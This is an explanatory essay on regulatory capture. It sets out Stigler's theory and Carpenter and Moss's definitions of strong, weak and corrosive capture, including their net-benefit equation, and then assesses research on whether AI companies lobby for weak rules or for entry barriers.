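# Corrosive capture and AI lobbying: Carpenter and Moss's account of industry influence that weakens regulation

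## What regulatory capture is, and when it is strong or weak

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its own regulation so that rules meant to protect the public end up serving the firms. Economists and political scientists have identified it in railroads, airlines, broadcasting, banking and offshore oil, and critics now make the same accusation against companies that lobby over laws for the most capable AI models. The accusation is easy to make because almost any rule helps some firm and almost every firm talks to its regulator. Capture therefore needs a definition narrow enough that an accusation can turn out to be wrong.

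Carpenter and Moss (2014) make the most careful attempt to define regulatory capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a volume they edited. Daniel Carpenter is a political scientist and David Moss is a historian of economic policy, and both taught at Harvard when the book came out. They were arguing against an older theory, and their definition makes little sense without it.

### Stigler's theory and the lesson others drew from it

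For much of the twentieth century, most economists saw regulation as the work of a benevolent planner who corrects market failures such as monopoly or pollution (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022, *George Stigler 50 Years Later*). The Chicago economist George Stigler had reason to doubt this. He and Claire Friedland had studied electric utilities and found no evidence that regulation lowered prices for consumers. This raised the question of why governments created regulation, and why it lasted, if it failed at its job.

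Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries acquire regulation "as a rule" and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. He analysed regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. In his account, the state sells its power to coerce, which an industry can use in four ways: to collect a subsidy, keep new firms out, hold down substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fix prices.

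Cash is usually not the best of the four for an industry, because newcomers can claim a share of it. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have satisfied the industry just as well, but existing refiners would have had to share it with any new ones.

In return for these benefits, the industry gives political parties the votes they need and resources such as campaign money and jobs for party workers. Voters put up with it because each of them loses little. For a driver, learning how the oil quota works would take more time and effort than the money lost to the quota is worth. Refiners have much more at stake, and they and their allies are few enough to organise.

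Stigler's evidence gave his theory only limited support. He showed, for instance, that in the early 1930s states set tighter weight limits on trucks where railroads ran short hauls and so faced the most competition from trucks. This is consistent with railroads having used their influence to get these limits, but Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, repeat another explanation from Carpenter. States with long hauls may have had fewer people per square mile, so heavy trucks endangered fewer people, and a legislature that cared only about the public might have allowed heavier trucks there too.

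Stigler's 1971 article doesn't use the phrase "regulatory capture" or call for abolishing regulation. Stigler ended with the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator of railroads and trucking, and said that the only way to get a different commission was to change its political support and stop rewarding commissioners for serving the carriers. Many readers drew the harsher conclusion that if regulation serves the regulated, it should be abolished. Carpenter and Moss describe this as a jump from "is" to "ought" and trace it to Stigler's own writings, which seems unfair to the 1971 article, though not to the school of thought that grew out of it.

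Their later example is *The Regulation of Entry*, a 2002 article by the World Bank economist Simeon Djankov and coauthors. It treated regulation as either good and in the public interest or bad and captured, and found from aggregate data that rules on starting a business brought no visible social benefit. Djankov and his World Bank colleagues then set up a programme that pressed governments around the world to loosen such rules.

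Abolishing regulation was sometimes good advice. In the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, the economist Sam Peltzman recalls sitting on a White House committee in 1970–71 that wanted more competition in freight. The existing rules mainly benefited truckers and their unionised workers, while shippers paid high prices and the railroads were going bankrupt. The truckers' lobby blocked the reform. A few years later President Ford revived it, Congress enacted the whole agenda within five years, freight prices fell and the railroads recovered. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a critical review of Carpenter and Moss's book, Wallach writes that deregulation also improved air travel and long-distance telephone calls for the public.

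Carpenter and Moss do not deny any of this, but they object that an industry's influence over a rule does not by itself show that the public would be better off without the rule. That depends on whether the harm the influence does outweighs the good the rule still does. An inspectorate that goes easy on the big meat packers may still prevent a great deal of food poisoning. Carpenter and Moss therefore treat capture as a matter of degree. Cary Coglianese, writing in ProMarket, finds the same gap in Stigler's account, in which regulators are either subservient to business or untouched by it.

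### The definition

Carpenter and Moss define capture as the result or process by which regulation, "in law or application", is "consistently or repeatedly ..." and toward what the regulated firms want, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Nearly every phrase narrows the definition. "Consistently or repeatedly", for example, means that a single ruling in the industry's favor is not capture.

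**Public interest** is the hardest term to define. Some people would measure it by what democratic majorities repeatedly choose, others by weighing costs and benefits as welfare economists do. Carpenter and Moss don't choose between these measures, but ask anyone alleging capture to offer a *defeasible* model of the public interest, which means a stated account of what would serve the public, specific enough for an opponent to argue against and show wrong. "Medicines should be safe" is too vague to qualify, but "No drug should reach the market before two independent trials have shown that it works" does qualify, because an opponent could argue that the delay causes more deaths than it prevents.

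Wallach calls this "exceptionally demanding", and he has a point. The editors' best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the American airline business. By Stigler's count, it had not admitted any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938. Even in this case, the editors concede in a footnote that the extent of the capture is hard to prove.

Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires **intent**, which rules out Stigler's method of deducing a policy's true purpose from who gains by it. They argue that an industry can gain from a rule by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or as a side effect of something that serves the public well. In a 2004 mathematical paper, Carpenter had shown how this can happen. A drug regulator that had no favourites and simply learned from evidence would have years of data on old firms and very little on new ones.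 The old firms' products would therefore carry less uncertainty and get easier treatment, giving those firms a lasting advantage without any lobbying.

In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers attributed the decision to established stations that wanted to shut out rivals. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the book's concluding chapter, report that a search of the record found no sign of improper pressure from broadcasters. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also backed the decision, to keep costs down and reception good.

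Carpenter and Moss require evidence of intent, so they will miss capture by firms that leave no evidence of their aims. They accept this because they think people see capture where there is none far more often than they miss real cases.

Carpenter and Moss use "regulated industry" as shorthand. They say "interest" could replace "industry", since a trade union or an activist group could also twist a rule to its own ends. They focus on business because it has a special position with respect to regulation, and because the early theorists did the same.

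**"In law or application"** means that capture can happen in the legislature that writes a statute or in the agency that carries it out. Stigler's examples of truck limits and occupational licences came mostly from statutes. The older writers worried about agencies, and often quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, told a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision and would see things more the railroads' way as it got older. But Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only that one interested observer predicted capture.

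The definition does not specify how firms must exert influence. Bribes, campaign donations, threats of a lawsuit and regulators' gradual adoption of an industry's way of thinking can all qualify, as long as the firms set out to change the rule and the change harmed the public.

### Strong and weak capture

Capture is *weak* when industry influence reduces the net benefit of a regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation. It is *strong* when that influence does so much damage that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a complete replacement of the policy and the agency behind it. Whether capture is strong or weak depends on how the captured rule compares with having no rule, while a comparison with an ideal version of the rule shows how much benefit has been lost to capture.

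In a footnote to their conclusion, Moss and Carpenter put this into a simple equation. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, and C the loss that capture causes, whether through lower benefits or higher costs. Let η (the Greek letter eta) be the cutoff: the smallest net benefit that makes a policy worth having. Without capture, the regulation is desirable if B − K is at least η. Capture is strong when it reverses that verdict:

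B − K − C < η

Solving for C gives the threshold between weak and strong, C′ = B − (η + K).

As a hypothetical example, suppose a rule has benefits of 100 and costs of 40, and η is 0, so any positive net benefit is enough. Without capture, the rule's net benefit to the public is 60, which is also the threshold between weak and strong capture. If capture costs the public 30, the public is still 30 better off than with no rule, so the capture is weak. If capture costs 70, the public is 10 worse off than with no rule, so the capture is strong.

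Weak capture can still do substantial harm. In the first case, the industry's influence has destroyed half of the rule's value. That is a good reason to fight the influence, but not to repeal the rule, because repeal would also lose the half that remains.

The choice of η also matters. If η is raised to 20, perhaps because setting up any new agency takes effort, the threshold drops to 40. A capture loss of 50 would then count as strong capture even though the public still gains 10. This departs slightly from the definition in words, under which capture is weak as long as net benefits are positive. The two definitions agree when η is zero. The equation doesn't cover rules whose costs would exceed their benefits even without lobbying, because they have no net benefit for capture to eliminate.

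This assumes that someone can observe B, K and C. C is the hardest to measure, because doing so requires knowing what the rule would have achieved without the industry's influence. The equation is therefore more useful for keeping an argument consistent than for computing an answer.

### How far influence bends a rule

Capture is also *pervasive* or *limited*, depending on how much industry influence changes the regulation, regardless of how much public benefit remains. This scale is easy to confuse with the one from weak to strong. In the equation, more pervasive capture means a larger C, while strength depends on how C compares with the public benefit the rule would have provided without capture.

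Whether capture is strong or weak therefore depends on the regulation's net benefit as well as the amount of influence. Suppose, again with invented numbers and η at 0, that a clean-water law has benefits of 1,000 and costs of 400, and that industry influence destroys 300. The public still keeps a net 300, so the capture is weak even though the influence is large. If a marginal licensing rule has benefits of 50 and costs of 40, a distortion of only 15 makes its net benefit negative, and the capture is strong.

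Carpenter and Moss conclude that capture can be weak even when officials write a rule solely to serve the industry, because its strength depends on the rule's effect on the public, not on the officials' intentions. Suppose the largest food companies obtain a hygiene standard only because it will burden small competitors. The public is still better off with the standard than without it if the benefit of keeping contaminated food off the shelves outweighs the higher prices. Carrigan and Coglianese similarly criticize Stigler for assuming that private and public interests conflict, when a regulation can sometimes serve both.

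In practice the scales are probably correlated, so pervasive capture is some evidence of strong capture. Moss and Carpenter suspect that both are rare and that most regulation suffers from weak capture at worst. They base this on the book's case studies, mainly of American agencies, where courts, the press, public comment periods and rival interests kept industry in check. The case studies are suggestive, but capture may seem rare partly because the definition requires proof of intent, which makes any kind of capture harder to prove.

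Wallach also distrusts the project because he thinks the new theory is meant to serve re-regulation, as the old one served deregulation. Either way, the word "capture" lets people attack an opponent's motives instead of arguing about policy. Carpenter has since partly moved toward Wallach's view. In an essay in the 2022 collection, he writes that "capture" has become "too sexy for its own (or our) good" and wonders whether to drop the word while continuing to study what it describes.

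### Degree and direction

The equation applies whether an industry pushes for more regulation or less. In *entry-barrier capture*, the kind Stigler described, incumbent firms obtain rules that keep competitors out. In *corrosive capture*, firms make rules less strict, less costly to them or less enforced than the statute or the public interest calls for. The loss C may be the higher prices a protected industry charges or the accidents a weakened safety rule no longer prevents. Either kind of loss can be above or below the threshold.

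The remedy for strong capture depends on its direction. Where capture has produced a rule that shields an industry from competition, repealing the rule may be enough. Where it has severely weakened a protection the public needs, repeal would remove what is left of it. This is why Carpenter and Moss define strong capture as capture so harmful that the public would be better off with either no regulation or a complete replacement.

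## Corrosive capture: influence that weakens or prevents rules

Unlike the firms Stigler described, which wanted regulation, firms in corrosive capture want less of it so that they no longer have to bear its costs. Carpenter and Moss say this capture occurs when organised firms make regulation "less robust" than the legislature intended or than the public interest would recommend. "Less robust" means that a rule is worded, applied or enforced less strictly, or at less cost to the firms, than it would be if it served the public.

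An agency that replaces a paper form with an electronic one makes its rule cheaper for firms without harming the public, so lower costs alone do not show corrosive capture. As with any claim of capture, the accuser also has to prove the industry's intent.

Moss and Carpenter think industry pressure to shrink regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to expand it. Health, safety and environmental rules have multiplied since the 1960s, and most firms experience them as a cost. The editors base this judgement on the literature and the book's case studies, and nobody has counted how often each kind of pressure occurs.

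### Statute or public interest

The definition offers two standards, what the legislature intended and what the public interest recommends. In an essay for ProMarket (2021), Carpenter suggests the statute as a workable measure, since Congress has passed it, the president has signed it and courts already check agencies' decisions against it. Using the public interest as the standard requires a separate argument, and he gives two examples of what could support one: economists' broad agreement on free trade and the evidence that tobacco damages health.

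A rule can follow the legislature's intent but fail the public interest, or the reverse. Suppose refineries persuade a legislature to exempt them from a pollution limit. An agency that applies the exemption follows the legislature's intent, but the public breathes dirtier air than a good rule would allow. Or suppose an old statute bans any trace of a chemical, and later research shows that tiny amounts are harmless. If manufacturers persuade the agency to tolerate tiny amounts, the rule is now weaker than the statute, but the public is better off.

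The chemical case would count as corrosive capture if judged against the statute, even though capture in general requires a move away from the public interest. The two definitions are consistent only if the person alleging capture treats the statute as the model of the public interest. That choice is defensible, but they have to make it before judging the regulator, because someone who can switch standards partway through will find almost any regulator guilty of capture.

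In the 1990s, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes under the federal law on food and drugs. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar attributes the opposition to capture by the tobacco industry. Wallach objects that cigarettes could never have met the law's safety standard for drugs, so applying it would seemingly have forced them off the market and possibly created a black market. Every former FDA chief counsel opposed the attempt, and a person could oppose it out of concern for the public.

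### How firms weaken rules

The most direct way to weaken a rule is to water down its text while an agency is writing it, or its interpretation afterwards. Firms can also press for weaker enforcement, but this influence is harder to see and easier to misread. Critics of American mine inspection saw capture in a recurring cycle of lax enforcement, a fatal accident and a short burst of strictness. The political scientists Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees affected inspectors' behaviour beyond any influence from the industry, and that enforcement toughened after well-publicised disasters. They use the term "conditional forbearance" for this leniency, which varies with the party in power and with public attention. Weak enforcement alone therefore doesn't prove capture.

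An agency may also do little enforcement because it is short of money. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Old and New Capture* reports that agencies with reduced resources typically take four to eight years or longer to issue a significant rule, and struggle to enforce the rules they have. The Center calls this "new capture", although it would meet Carpenter and Moss's definition only if firms had pushed for the shortage.

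Another approach is to change the limits of an agency's authority so that a potentially aggressive regulator has no power over the firm. Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, can remove a state's authority in this way. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to federal savings institutions and national banks, so states could not enforce even strict lending laws against them. Carpenter and Moss offer the rulings as an example of plausible capture, but their introduction doesn't give the evidence of intent that their own definition requires.

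Banks could also choose their markets or legal form to come under the least rigorous regulator, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. This changes which rules apply to a bank but not the rules themselves. The practice weakens regulation more widely if regulators relax their rules to keep firms from leaving.

Regulators may treat firms leniently without noticing that they have been influenced. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this *cultural capture*. His chapter describes regulators who come to identify with the people they regulate, defer to high-status executives and avoid conflict with people they meet face to face. Carpenter and Moss suspect this works better for weakening rules than for building entry barriers, because every firm can support a message of lower costs, while an entry barrier helps some firms and hurts others. They would still want proof that the firms set out to shape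 how regulators think.

### The Food and Drug Administration

Carpenter (2014), in *Corrosive Capture?*, tests the concept on the FDA's regulation of medicines. The agency decides whether a new drug may go on sale, which Carpenter calls gatekeeping power. He grants that this power makes the FDA an obvious candidate for capture. The drug industry supplies a world market of nearly $1 trillion, and its largest firms would seem well placed to use the approval process against newcomers.

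Wallach says the chapter provides evidence that this older, protective kind of capture does not fit the FDA. Carpenter recalls in ProMarket that the laws of 1938 and 1962 made it harder to bring a drug to market, and that the established drug companies that stood to gain most from them fought both laws hard. He and his colleagues also found that his 2004 model of a regulator without favourites matched the FDA's behaviour far better than Stigler's theory did.

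Carpenter is more sympathetic to the charge of corrosion, which centres on money. User fees from drug companies fund a critical part of the FDA's drug programme. The fees expire every five years, and before Congress renews them, the agency must negotiate performance goals with the industry, including how quickly it will decide on applications. POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, explains in *FDA Depends on Industry Funding* that the talks produce recommendations for Congress and a "commitment letter" from the agency. It quotes Carpenter as saying the system is "unique in the degree to which industry sets the terms of the agenda".

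In Wallach's summary, the chapter's worry is that the fees have allowed the industry's political organisations "to shape the conversation about how drugs ought to be regulated", leading to hurried, lax reviews and a generally deregulatory culture. Others have gone further. The physician Marcia Angell complained in The New York Review of Books that Carpenter's earlier book on the FDA paid little attention to the agency's independence from the industry, which she considered fundamental. *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, argues that the fees give industry influence over approvals without protecting the agency from politics, since the agency stops collecting them during government shutdowns.

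This is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't establish capture. Congress authorised the fees and required the negotiations, so an FDA that works to the agreed deadlines is doing roughly what Congress asked. The public interest standard depends on whether drugs approved too quickly do more harm than useful drugs do good by arriving sooner, and knowing who set the agenda doesn't settle that. In his other ProMarket essay, Carpenter classes the FDA's regulation of medical devices as only weak capture.

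### Legislatures and agencies

Carpenter and Moss think deregulation is less likely to count as capture when elected legislators carry it out than when an agency does, because voters have some say over legislators through repeated elections. An agency that lets a law decay does so without the voters' express approval, and often because it has drifted away from its statutory duties and the legislature.

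This is close to true by definition under the statutory yardstick, because a legislature that repeals its own law can hardly fall short of its own intentions. The argument is much weaker under the public interest yardstick, and the best evidence against it comes from a footnote by Carpenter and Moss. They describe statutes as a principal means by which industries get regulation to serve them, through campaign money, voting blocs and hints of future jobs. They add that once a statute favours the industry, it is very hard to steer the agency back toward the public interest. An industry that can obtain a law with those tools can surely use them to get one repealed.

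Elections also signal approval only of what voters notice. Georgetown Law's *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* draws on the political scientist Elmer Schattschneider's theory that corporate influence on a decision falls as public involvement rises. A party that campaigns on repealing a well-known law and then repeals it can fairly claim the voters' approval, but a legislator who slips an exemption into a long budget bill cannot. Moss and the researcher Mary Oey found that publicity can turn a legislature against a powerful industry. In 1980 Congress passed Superfund, a toxic waste cleanup law, over the chemical industry's vehement objections after the national press had reported on Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State contaminated by buried chemicals.

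Agencies are not as remote from elections as the argument implies. Gordon and Hafer describe the lenient periods in mine inspection as "electorally sanctioned pro-business government", because voters had chosen the president who appointed the agency's leaders. The mortgage deregulation had much less electoral approval, since federal agencies overrode laws that elected state legislatures had passed. The visibility of a decision therefore seems a better guide than the branch of government that made it.

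### Posner's objection

In his chapter of the book, *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, Richard Posner (2014), a federal appeals judge and a pioneer of the economic analysis of law, doubts that "capture" is still a useful word. He reserves it for cases where firms fight their regulator, win, and make the agency serve them. The early theorists studied agencies that each ran a single industry and could operate much like a cartel. Since the 1970s, broader agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency have become prominent, and most disputes about them concern how strict their rules should be. Firms usually want lower compliance costs from these agencies rather than control of them to use against competitors, so Posner suggests retiring the term.

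Moss and Carpenter accept Posner's history and reply only that they favour a broader definition. That is a weak argument, but Posner's own image of a captured agency as a vassal partly supports them. A vassal can serve its lord by doing nothing, so an agency that firms have bullied into leaving them alone fits his definition well enough. The image fits lobbying of a legislature badly, because Posner expressly excludes laws that legislators intend to benefit the firms.

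His objection is strongest against loose use of the word "capture". A company that asks for a rule that is cheaper to follow is taking part in ordinary politics, and it may be right about the rule. Carpenter and Moss would need evidence that the industry's efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of a shift away from the public interest before calling the outcome capture. Carpenter concedes in ProMarket that proving corrosive capture "is not easy".

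### Where the strong/weak scale fails

In Moss and Carpenter's test for strong capture, B − K − C < η, C is a pure loss to the public. But firms that weaken a rule usually want to lower its costs, so for corrosive capture, C has to be the lost benefits minus the savings.

If lobbying cuts the earlier rule's benefits from 100 to 30 and its costs from 40 to 10, with η still at 0, the public loses 70 in benefits but saves 30 in costs, so C is 40. The public still gains 20 from the rule, so the capture is weak. Counting only the lost benefits would give 100 − 40 − 70 = −10 and make the capture look strong. If lobbying reduced the costs by more than the benefits, C would be negative, meaning the public would have gained from the change.

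Strong corrosive capture is therefore harder to produce than it sounds. As firms weaken a rule, its benefits and costs both shrink toward zero, but when η is 0, capture counts as strong only if the net benefit is negative. That happens only if the rule loses most of its protective effect while still imposing substantial costs. For example, inspectors might keep demanding paperwork after they have stopped looking for hazards, or an official seal of approval might give people false confidence in a dangerous product.

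Carpenter and Moss do not work through what happens when firms prevent a rule from existing. Suppose the rule worth a net 60 is still a bill, and lobbying defeats it. The public loses the full 60 and ends up with 0, the same as with no regulation. This is neither strong capture, which requires a net benefit below 0, nor weak capture, which requires a positive one. Yet if the bill had passed and lobbying had then reduced its net benefit to −1, the capture would count as strong, even though the public would have lost only 1 more.

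Raising η to 20 would classify the blocked bill as strong capture, but the advice for strong capture is to remove or replace the regulation, and here there is no regulation. It makes more sense to report the loss, C = 60, without a label. That figure assumes the bill would have passed without the lobbying. If it would have had an even chance then, the expected loss is 30.

Preemption raises a different problem, because the answer depends on what "no regulation" means. Suppose a weak federal law has a net benefit of 20 and displaces state laws with a combined net benefit of 50. The public gains 20 compared with having no law anywhere, but loses 30 compared with keeping the state laws. The 50 must already account for the expense of complying with different rules in different states, since saving that expense is a standard argument for preemption.

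In a footnote, Carpenter and Moss define the baseline as the nonexistence of the captured regulation, which would leave the state laws in force, but then describe it as "a state of non-regulation", which would mean no state laws either. The first reading is better, because repealing the federal law would give the states their powers back. The equation fits this reading if η is set at 50, the value of the alternative. The federal law's value of 20 is then below η, so the capture is strong. The choice of baseline also matters for proposals to override state AI laws. Floor preemption, which leaves stricter state laws standing, would avoid much of the loss.

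### Replacing and protecting regulation

Repeal would only remove the constraints that the firms had already weakened, so Carpenter and Moss suggest that strong corrosive capture may call for a new framework that imposes the constraints the statute or the public interest requires. They call this the "blow it up and start over" approach. The federal law in the example above is an exception, because repealing it would let good state laws take effect.

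Moss and Carpenter give two examples of replacing an agency. France set up a new drug regulator after the scandal over the medicine Mediator, and the US Interior Department broke up its Minerals Management Service after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Another chapter of their book, by the public administration scholar Christopher Carrigan, complicates the American example. Carrigan acknowledges documented bribery and excessive gifts at the Service, but finds that voters and legislators had also wanted it to put energy production first. It was following its mandate when it rushed to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf of Mexico to development. A new agency with the same mandate could easily act the same way.

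Where capture is weak, the task is to make existing regulation harder to corrode. The political scientist Susan Webb Yackee studied rulemaking at the US Department of Transportation from 2002 to 2005. Yackee (2013), in *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking*, counts only control of an agency, not influence over it, as capture. She suggests that state and local officials who comment on draft federal rules can counter business influence. They may be especially useful against corrosion, since they often have to deal with the consequences when a federal rule is too weak. Wallach doubts her diagnosis of capture at the department, because she gives no account of the public interest and cannot tell a captured agency from one that business has persuaded with good arguments. Her suggestion about state and local officials doesn't depend on that diagnosis, but their comments can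 help only once an agency has proposed a rule.

Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz address the rules that agencies never propose. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, reviews agencies' major rules using cost-benefit analysis. Livermore and Revesz want it to review inaction more thoroughly too. They think the office is hard to capture because it deals with every subject and so isn't lobbied by just one industry. Its analyses could also supply estimates of B and K, even for a rule that has only been proposed. But an office that can send back a strict rule for more analysis can also delay it, so their plan helps against corrosive capture only if the office is as demanding of agencies that don't act as it is of those that do.

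Elizabeth Magill, another legal scholar, would let more people sue and let courts review more failures to act and patterns of enforcement. Judges have life tenure and less reason to please an industry, but they can step in only after the event, and only if someone sues. Daniel Schwarcz, who studied insurance regulation, proposes giving consumers official representatives in the regulatory process, and Kwak would have agencies appoint internal devil's advocates.

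These safeguards take staff and time, which an underfunded agency lacks. The Center for Progressive Reform would start by removing unnecessary procedures and raising agencies' budgets. This conflicts with adding safeguards, because each new review gives a well-funded industry another chance to slow a rule down. Nearly all of the safeguards also apply to agencies rather than legislatures. When firms weaken or kill a bill in the legislature, the main check the editors identify is press coverage that makes voters notice.

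## Which kind of capture AI companies are said to seek

Some critics say the leading AI companies want strict rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow, which would be entry-barrier capture. Others say the companies want weak rules or none, which would be corrosive capture. People call both "regulatory capture", although Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that most commentators on AI governance use the phrase only for the kind Stigler described.

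### What policy experts feared in early 2024

Kevin Wei and three coauthors studied what would count as capture of US policy on general-purpose AI and how companies were trying to achieve it. Because most lobbying happens in private, they interviewed people who had seen it firsthand. Wei held 17 online interviews in January and February 2024, including one with a group, and each lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

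One interview was with a current congressional staffer, one with a former staffer, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of those ten were in Europe. The team invited people of different political outlooks but did not contact anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. The sample was not random, and the results are outsiders' views of what the companies wanted.

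Wei asked the interviewees what AI regulation should achieve, which companies were involved and what those companies wanted. Wei then showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked what was missing and what mattered most at the time. Two authors drew up codes for the answers, the other two labelled the transcripts independently, and the first two settled the disagreements. They report very high agreement but give no figure. Because all the interviewees saw the same table, the counts may partly reflect what was on it.

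Most interviewees feared that capture would make regulation too weak or prevent it altogether. They described exemptions for particular companies, duties shifted from the developers of a model to the businesses that deploy it, and an industry left to regulate itself. One example was lobbying over the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Companies had pushed for a broad open-source exemption and for a higher computing threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced.

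Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said that developers had not yet made their products commercially successful and so were not trying to protect a market. The other said that regulatory barriers didn't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because the cost of training already kept most firms out.

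The commercial reason no longer holds. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The cost of training is still a good reason to doubt that rules are what keep new firms from building the largest models, but it is weak evidence about firms that build smaller ones.

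Agenda-setting was the channel of influence that interviewees named most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means steering which problems and remedies officials discuss, for instance by warning that regulation would make the United States lose an AI "arms race" with China. Interviewees named advocacy, which ranges from formal lobbying to private dinners, in 13 interviews. They named academic capture, such as funding university labs that cannot afford their own computing power, in ten, and information management, in which companies withhold facts about their models or release only the flattering facts, in nine. The counts measure how many interviews included a channel as important, not how much it changed policy.

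Most interviewees did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, although many worried about the industry's influence. Wei and colleagues also caution against calling it captured. The debates were ongoing, and the interviewees disagreed about what the rules were for. They named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Even this small group of specialists had no shared model of the public interest, which Carpenter and Moss ask anyone alleging capture to provide.

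The findings describe early 2024, when no government in the US, UK or EU was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the interviewees said less about lax enforcement. None of them thought companies were then seeking capture through the structure of government, a category in which the authors include federal preemption of state laws.

The paper's main recommendation is to build expertise that doesn't depend on the companies, through more technical staff in government, publicly owned computing infrastructure, and independent funding for academics, advocacy groups and auditors. It also suggests stricter conflict-of-interest checks on officials who leave for industry, disclosure rules for lobbying, and a way for outside groups to take part before anyone drafts a bill. Most interviewees doubted that transparency alone would be enough. Government expertise would help against either kind of capture,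 since officials could recognise both loopholes and pointless burdens.

### A definition without a test of intent

Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. They cite Carpenter's chapter on the Food and Drug Administration for the idea that capture can mean too little regulation, but they do not adopt his term "corrosive capture." In the published article, the word "corrosive" appears only in the chapter's title in the reference list.

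Unlike Carpenter and Moss, Wei and colleagues do not test separately for intent, although some of their channels imply it. Procedural obstruction, for example, is intentional by definition. But a legislator who plays golf with executives may come to share their views without anyone having planned it, and under Wei and colleagues' looser definition this could be cultural capture if the resulting policy harmed the public.

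Leaving out intent makes sense for a study of outsiders, who could hardly have proved what companies intended. But a finding of capture then depends almost entirely on showing that the policy was bad for the public.

### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic and want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They list 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hyping a technology, and count 249 instances of them in 100 news articles.

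Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that experts had compiled for its relevance to regulation and the shaping of public debate. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the final negotiations over the EU AI Act and the global AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. The team started with 24,629 search results, narrowed them to 181 relevant Reuters articles and sampled from those.

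The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. These percentages don't measure how much lobbying takes place, since reporters don't see most of it and editors choose what is news.

Two researchers labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped the labels they could not agree on. For example, one researcher had labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence startup as economic coercion of the German government. The team dropped that label after restricting economic coercion to explicit threats. Such discussions catch mistakes,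 but with so little agreement at the start, another team could easily have counted well above or below 249.

Carpenter and Moss would not count some of the mechanisms as capture. One of the most common is disregard for existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. A company does not weaken a law just by breaking it, so this becomes corrosive capture only if the company also gets the authorities to tolerate such violations.

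The study is better evidence of which arguments the press was reporting. Birhane and colleagues found narratives that they thought rationalised capture in 49 of the articles. The most frequent were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of all articles) and that it is red tape (15%). Both are arguments for fewer rules, which fits what Wei's interviewees feared. However, a company seeking strict rules to burden its rivals would talk about safety rather than complain of red tape, and an annotator might record that as "ethics washing" or not at all. The count is therefore weak evidence against the charge that AI companies seek regulation as a barrier to entry.

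Birhane and colleagues write that they do not seek to quantify how much capture occurs. This is the right way to read their data, but it is hard to reconcile with calling the situation an emergency.

### The case that strict rules protect the leaders

The best argument for the entry-barrier reading is that fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose that audits and safety reports cost any developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $50 million. The large company might welcome the rule, despite having to pay too, because it would hurt smaller rivals far more.

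A former congressional staffer told Wei that big companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which would force "competitors . . . to be operating at that level" while requiring little new spending of their own. Another interviewee thought that voluntary safety policies, such as the one Anthropic published in 2023, were in effect setting the agenda for regulation.

AI regulation may also be unusually easy to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Thomas Metcalf's article *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) for three reasons: the technology changes fast, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. A regulator that has to ask the leading developers which risks matter and how to test for them could end up with standards that suit those developers, even if no one is corrupt.

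*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the danger of capture as an argument against a central AI regulator. It adds that AI threatens the income of other powerful groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. These groups might want a regulator to hold AI back, much as Stigler's butter producers wanted to suppress margarine.

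These are good reasons to expect capture, but they do not show which kind to expect. A company that knows more than its regulator can talk the regulator out of a useful rule as easily as into a burdensome one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also cites Carpenter and Moss's book, though Carpenter and Moss, who edited it, usually prefer safeguards to having no regulator.

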